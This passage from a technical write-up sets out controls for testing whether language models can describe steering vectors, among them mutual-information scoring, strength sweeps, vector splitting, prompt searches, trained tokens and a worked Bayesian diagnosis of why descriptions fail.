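When the models described the vectors in their own words, the trace added almost nothing. But in this format, unlike the one that gave them options to choose from, the models also wrote text while steered, and they could still read that text after the researchers had removed the trace. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the difference came from the options.

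Accuracy can overstate how much a describer knows about a vector. If a model picks "calm" every time and "calm" is the right answer in one trial out of ten, it scores 10 percent without reading anything. Mutual information corrects for such habits:

I = Σ p(v, a) log₂ [p(v, a) / (p(v) p(a))]

Here p(v, a) is the share of trials with vector v and answer a. A describer that always gives the same answer scores 0 bits, and one that perfectly identifies ten equally common vectors scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used this measure for concept identification. At its best layer and prompt, Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.92 bits, just under the one bit needed to tell two equally likely concepts apart without error. Most conditions stayed below 0.6 bits.

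A related control tests whether the model is reluctant or unable to name the injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* starts the model's reply with an admission that it detects an injected thought, so the model only has to name it. If naming improves, the model had been reluctant. But steering also makes the concept's name more likely to appear in the reply, so this control works better if steering is off while the model answers.

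### A sweep over strength

In a sweep, the researcher collects descriptions at several values of r, from too weak to notice to strong enough to garble the text. The researcher then uses plug-in evaluation to compare each description with the model's behavior at the same strength. The researcher also asks an unrelated question at every strength to find where the model stops being able to answer at all.

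If damage caused the failure, the description should improve as r falls. A mixed vector may show one effect at low strength and another at high strength, as when the pirate vector seemed to go from thoughts of the sea to pirate dialect. If the target is ineffable or the describer is weak, descriptions should be poor at every strength, so the sweep can't separate these two readings.

An oracle has to read the steered activations for this test, because norm matching hides the strength of a bare vector.

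Choosing the steering strength after seeing which one scores best also inflates the result. Black and Bloom set each vector's strength to the one where introspection accuracy peaked in a small trial. That is reasonable for testing whether a model can ever identify a vector, but a researcher who wants a typical success rate should choose the strength on one set of questions and report the score on another.

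### Splitting and adding detail

To test for a mixture, the researcher splits the vector, steers with each part to confirm that it has its own effect, and has the describer describe each part separately. The researcher then puts these descriptions into one prompt. If that prompt closes most of a gap that the original description left, the vector was probably mixed.

The combined text is longer than the original, and the extra length could help by itself. A fair comparison would therefore allow the description of the whole vector as many words as the descriptions of its parts combined. It would also test an arbitrary split of the vector. If the descriptions of two arbitrary parts work just as well, the gain came from asking the model twice.

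Mayne and colleagues found that splitting a steering vector by putting it directly through a sparse autoencoder can produce parts that the vector doesn't contain. Splitting the differences between individual examples instead avoids some of this problem.

Adding detail tests whether a description is too coarse. The researcher starts with the describer's first phrase, adds one statement at a time and measures the share of the gap closed after each. The statements can come from follow-up questions, from a person who has read the steered text, or from the residual method. If the description is coarse, the share should rise as details are added. If the vector is a mixture, the share may barely move until a statement describes the missing effect, and then jump. If the target is ineffable, the share should level off well short of 80 percent.

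The order of the statements affects how much each seems to add, so the researcher should try several orders. Adding statements of the same length about an unrelated behavior would show whether a longer instruction changes the score regardless of its content. A small model's score may also plateau because the model fails to follow a long instruction, even when every statement in it is right.

### A search over prompts

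All the controls so far depend on a person or a model suggesting the right words. A prompt search avoids this by trying strings of tokens and keeping those that bring the model closest to the target.

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* gives a full procedure. The search starts with 20 copies of the token "x" after the user's question. At each step, it uses gradients to list the 256 most promising replacements for every position, tests 512 strings with one token changed, and keeps the best. After 250 steps it has tested about 128,000 strings. The best string is the one that minimizes

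Σ ‖activation with the string − activation with steering‖²

The sum covers four layers and the fixed tokens between the question and the answer.

One vector makes Gemma-2-2B answer in German. Adding it at those tokens worked on 90 percent of 30 questions, and strings found separately for each question worked on 86.7 percent. A single string trained on 20 questions worked on 73.3 percent of 30 new ones. In the most successful search, GPT-5.5 rewrote the string as fluent text halfway through. When the search ended, the resulting string worked on 96.7 percent of new questions, slightly better than the vector.

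The search kept changing that string after the rewrite, so it may no longer have been readable. Rewriting the string only at the end gave a success rate of 70 percent with GPT-5.5 and zero with Llama-3.1-8B. So a string can work even when a poor rewrite of it fails completely, which is the weak-describer problem again.

German is an easy target, since anyone could have suggested "answer in German", but this makes it a useful known case for testing the search. On the same questions and with the same number of steps, a search for strings that make the model begin with a set German sentence succeeded only 36.7 percent of the time. A search that matched only the angle between the activations and the vector reached 40 or 53.3 percent, depending on which tokens it used. Someone who had tried only one of these searches might have concluded that prompts can't do what this vector does.

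The researcher should judge the final string by the model's behavior, because an exact match of activations is almost surely impossible. Mishra and colleagues found that even when Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct copied a steered answer word for word, its activations on that answer still differed from the steered ones.

A search can also find a prompt that merely copies the steered answer. Mishra and colleagues tried GEPA, a method in which a language model repeatedly revises a prompt. It typically produced prompts that quoted part of the steered answer and told the model to repeat it. A researcher can catch this by requiring one prompt to work on many new questions.

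If the search finds nonsense text that works, the target isn't strictly ineffable, because nonsense is still text. Someone who wants a description people can understand should restrict the search to readable text or test separately whether a readable version works. A failed search, like a describer's failure, is weak evidence that the target is ineffable unless the search usually succeeds on similar targets.

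### A trained word as a ceiling

For this control, the researcher trains a new word on text that the steered model wrote, then measures how much of the gap the word closes in the unsteered model. If the word reproduces the behavior, the model can produce that behavior from its input alone, without steering.

Even so, the trained word may be impossible to imitate with any combination of ordinary words. Training can put its embedding anywhere in a continuous space, whereas a sentence can only combine the limited number of fixed embeddings that ordinary words have.

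Looking up the nearest ordinary words doesn't help. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, trained continuous prompts for GPT-2 Large, which are like several trained words in a row. The prompts had to do well on a classification task while staying close to a text unrelated to it. The training loss was

loss = task loss + γ × distance from the chosen text

With γ = 0.01, the prompts' nearest words overlapped almost completely with the chosen text on four of the five tasks, and accuracy was at most about 2 percent lower than without the constraint. On movie reviews, accuracy fell from 92.4 to 91.9 percent. A prompt could therefore classify reviews well even when its nearest words were instructions for a different task.

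This evidence is old, comes from a small model, and applies less clearly to a single trained word. With prompts of only four tokens, Khashabi and colleagues had trouble keeping accuracy high while the nearest words formed an unrelated text. But they also found that the mismatch between a prompt's nearest words and its effect grew with model size, so the nearest ordinary words are still a poor guide to what a trained word does.

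A trained word can work where a description fails even when ordinary words exist, as happened with the frequent use of "like", so that pattern alone doesn't establish ineffability. A description also sometimes does better than a trained word, which makes the trained word an imperfect upper bound. Hewitt and colleagues add that training can make embeddings unusually long, which raises the off-distribution problem again, this time at the input. They tested a penalty that keeps the length near 1, which tended to improve results when they trained with several prompt templates.

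If the trained word fails, one embedding may not be enough, or the training may have gone wrong. The researcher can try several trained tokens before concluding that no input can produce the effect. Mishra and colleagues tried up to 15 in preliminary experiments and still couldn't reproduce the steered answers. If no input works, the target is ineffable by definition, but a lack of words isn't the cause.

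### Several controls on the same vectors

No published study seems to run all of these controls on the same steering vectors. Black and Bloom come closest. They gave their 40 vectors equal lengths, tuned the steering strength for each, included trials without steering, and compared written descriptions with choices in two models.

They also reported that the benefit from the steering trace on each vector had a correlation of 0.58 between Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Since both models struggled with some of the same vectors, part of the difficulty probably comes from the vectors or from something the models share, such as their training data. The 8B model's identification improved by an average of 14 points for pleasant states and 5 points for unpleasant ones, so a set of known vectors should also match the target's tone.

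Black and Bloom didn't put the descriptions through plug-in evaluation, split the vectors, search for prompts or train words, so their results can't show why a particular vector was hard to describe. They ran most of the experiments in two or three days at a hackathon. The study of the "evil" vector included a trained word and a plug-in style prompt for dread, but no matched known vectors and no steering with the vector's parts.

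### A worked diagnosis

In a hypothetical case, a description closes 20 percent of the gap for some vector, and the tolerance is 20 percentage points. Because the steered model still answers unrelated questions normally, if the activations are off-distribution, the problem is probably the vector's direction, which the known vectors needn't share.

Each of the five readings starts at 20 percent. After each test, the researcher multiplies each reading's share by the probability of the result if that reading is true, then rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent.

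The describer first passes the known-vector test. The probability of passing is 0.1 if the describer is weak and 0.8 otherwise, so the weak reading falls to

0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.02 / 0.66, or about 3 percent

The researcher then splits the vector and has the describer describe the parts. Together, those descriptions close 85 percent of the gap.

| Reading | After known vectors | Probability that the parts succeed | After describing the parts |
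|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 24% | 0.8 | 63% |
| Coarse | 24% | 0.3 | 24% |
| Off-distribution | 24% | 0.1 | 8% |
| Ineffable | 24% | 0.05 | 4% |
| Weak describer | 3% | 0.1 | 1% |

The vector is probably mixed. Coarseness still has a probability of about a quarter, because describing the parts also adds detail. A text that closes 85 percent of the gap is within the tolerance, which rules out ineffability if the score is right. Ineffability has the remaining 4 percent because the score could be wrong, for example if the judge missed part of the behavior.

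The result changes if two causes can act together. Suppose the researcher starts by giving 20 percent to "both mixed and coarse" and 16 percent to each single cause. A describer with both problems passes the known-vector test with probability 0.8. It succeeds on the vector's parts with probability 0.5, since its descriptions may still be too coarse. After both tests, the probabilities are 42 percent for "only mixed", 33 percent for "both" and 16 percent for "only coarse". The chance that the vector is mixed is then 75 percent, compared with 63 percent when only single causes are allowed. But there is also a 49 percent chance that coarseness plays a role, so fixing the mixture might not be enough.

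A failure can also have two causes, and each is harder to identify if fixing it alone helps only a little. Suppose that describing the parts raises the score from 20 to 45 percent, and adding detail to the original description raises it to 30. A researcher who tried these fixes only separately might suspect that no words would work, even though adding detail to the descriptions of the parts could raise the score to 85. When two fixes each help a little, the researcher should try them together before ruling either out.

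If the parts had failed to reach 80 percent, the same probabilities would have put the ineffable reading at 33 percent, off-distribution at 31 and coarse at 24, so two tests would not have settled which reading was right. The value of a prompt search would then depend on how often it finds a suitable text when one exists. If it does so 70 percent of the time, a failed search raises the ineffable reading from 33 to 62 percent. With a 20 percent success rate, a failed search raises it only to 38 percent.

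All these probabilities are guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the tests don't fail for a shared reason. A researcher can replace some of the guesses with measurements, for example by running the same tests on deliberately mixed vectors to see how often describing the parts succeeds.

### The order of tests

Cheap tests should come first, and the researcher can stop looking for a description as soon as some text reproduces the behavior. A sensible order is:

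1. Confirm that the vector has a clear effect, that the score measures it, and that the model can still answer unrelated questions.
2. Run the describer with no vector, with random directions and with known vectors. This needs only more questions to the same describer.
3. Offer a choice of descriptions and sweep the strength.
4. Add detail, describe the parts, and try both together. Each new description needs its own plug-in evaluation.
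5. Use a stronger describer. This is cheap if one exists for the model and expensive if the researcher has to train it.
6. Train a word on the steered text. Hewitt and colleagues used 2,100 training examples per word.
7. Search for a prompt. A search like the one for German, run on 20 questions at once, needs roughly 2.6 million evaluations.

Testing the trained word first helps the researcher decide whether to run the search. If the word works, the input can produce the behavior, so a search could succeed. If the word fails and several trained tokens also fail, a search over ordinary tokens is unlikely to succeed.

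Ineffability is the best explanation only if several conditions hold. The vector must have a stable effect on coherent text. A describer that succeeds on known vectors of the same kind must fail on this one, and so must a second describer that works differently. Descriptions of the parts must remain inadequate even with added detail. Prompt searches must fail on the target after succeeding on most comparable behaviors that have a known description. In the invented case, if a search succeeds on 70 percent of such behaviors, a second search that fails independently would raise the probability of ineffability from 62 to 85 percent. If a trained word then reproduced the behavior, the conclusion would be more specific: the model can produce the behavior from its input, but no ordinary text tried so far has elicited it.

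Even then, the conclusion would hold only for that model, text length and tolerance.
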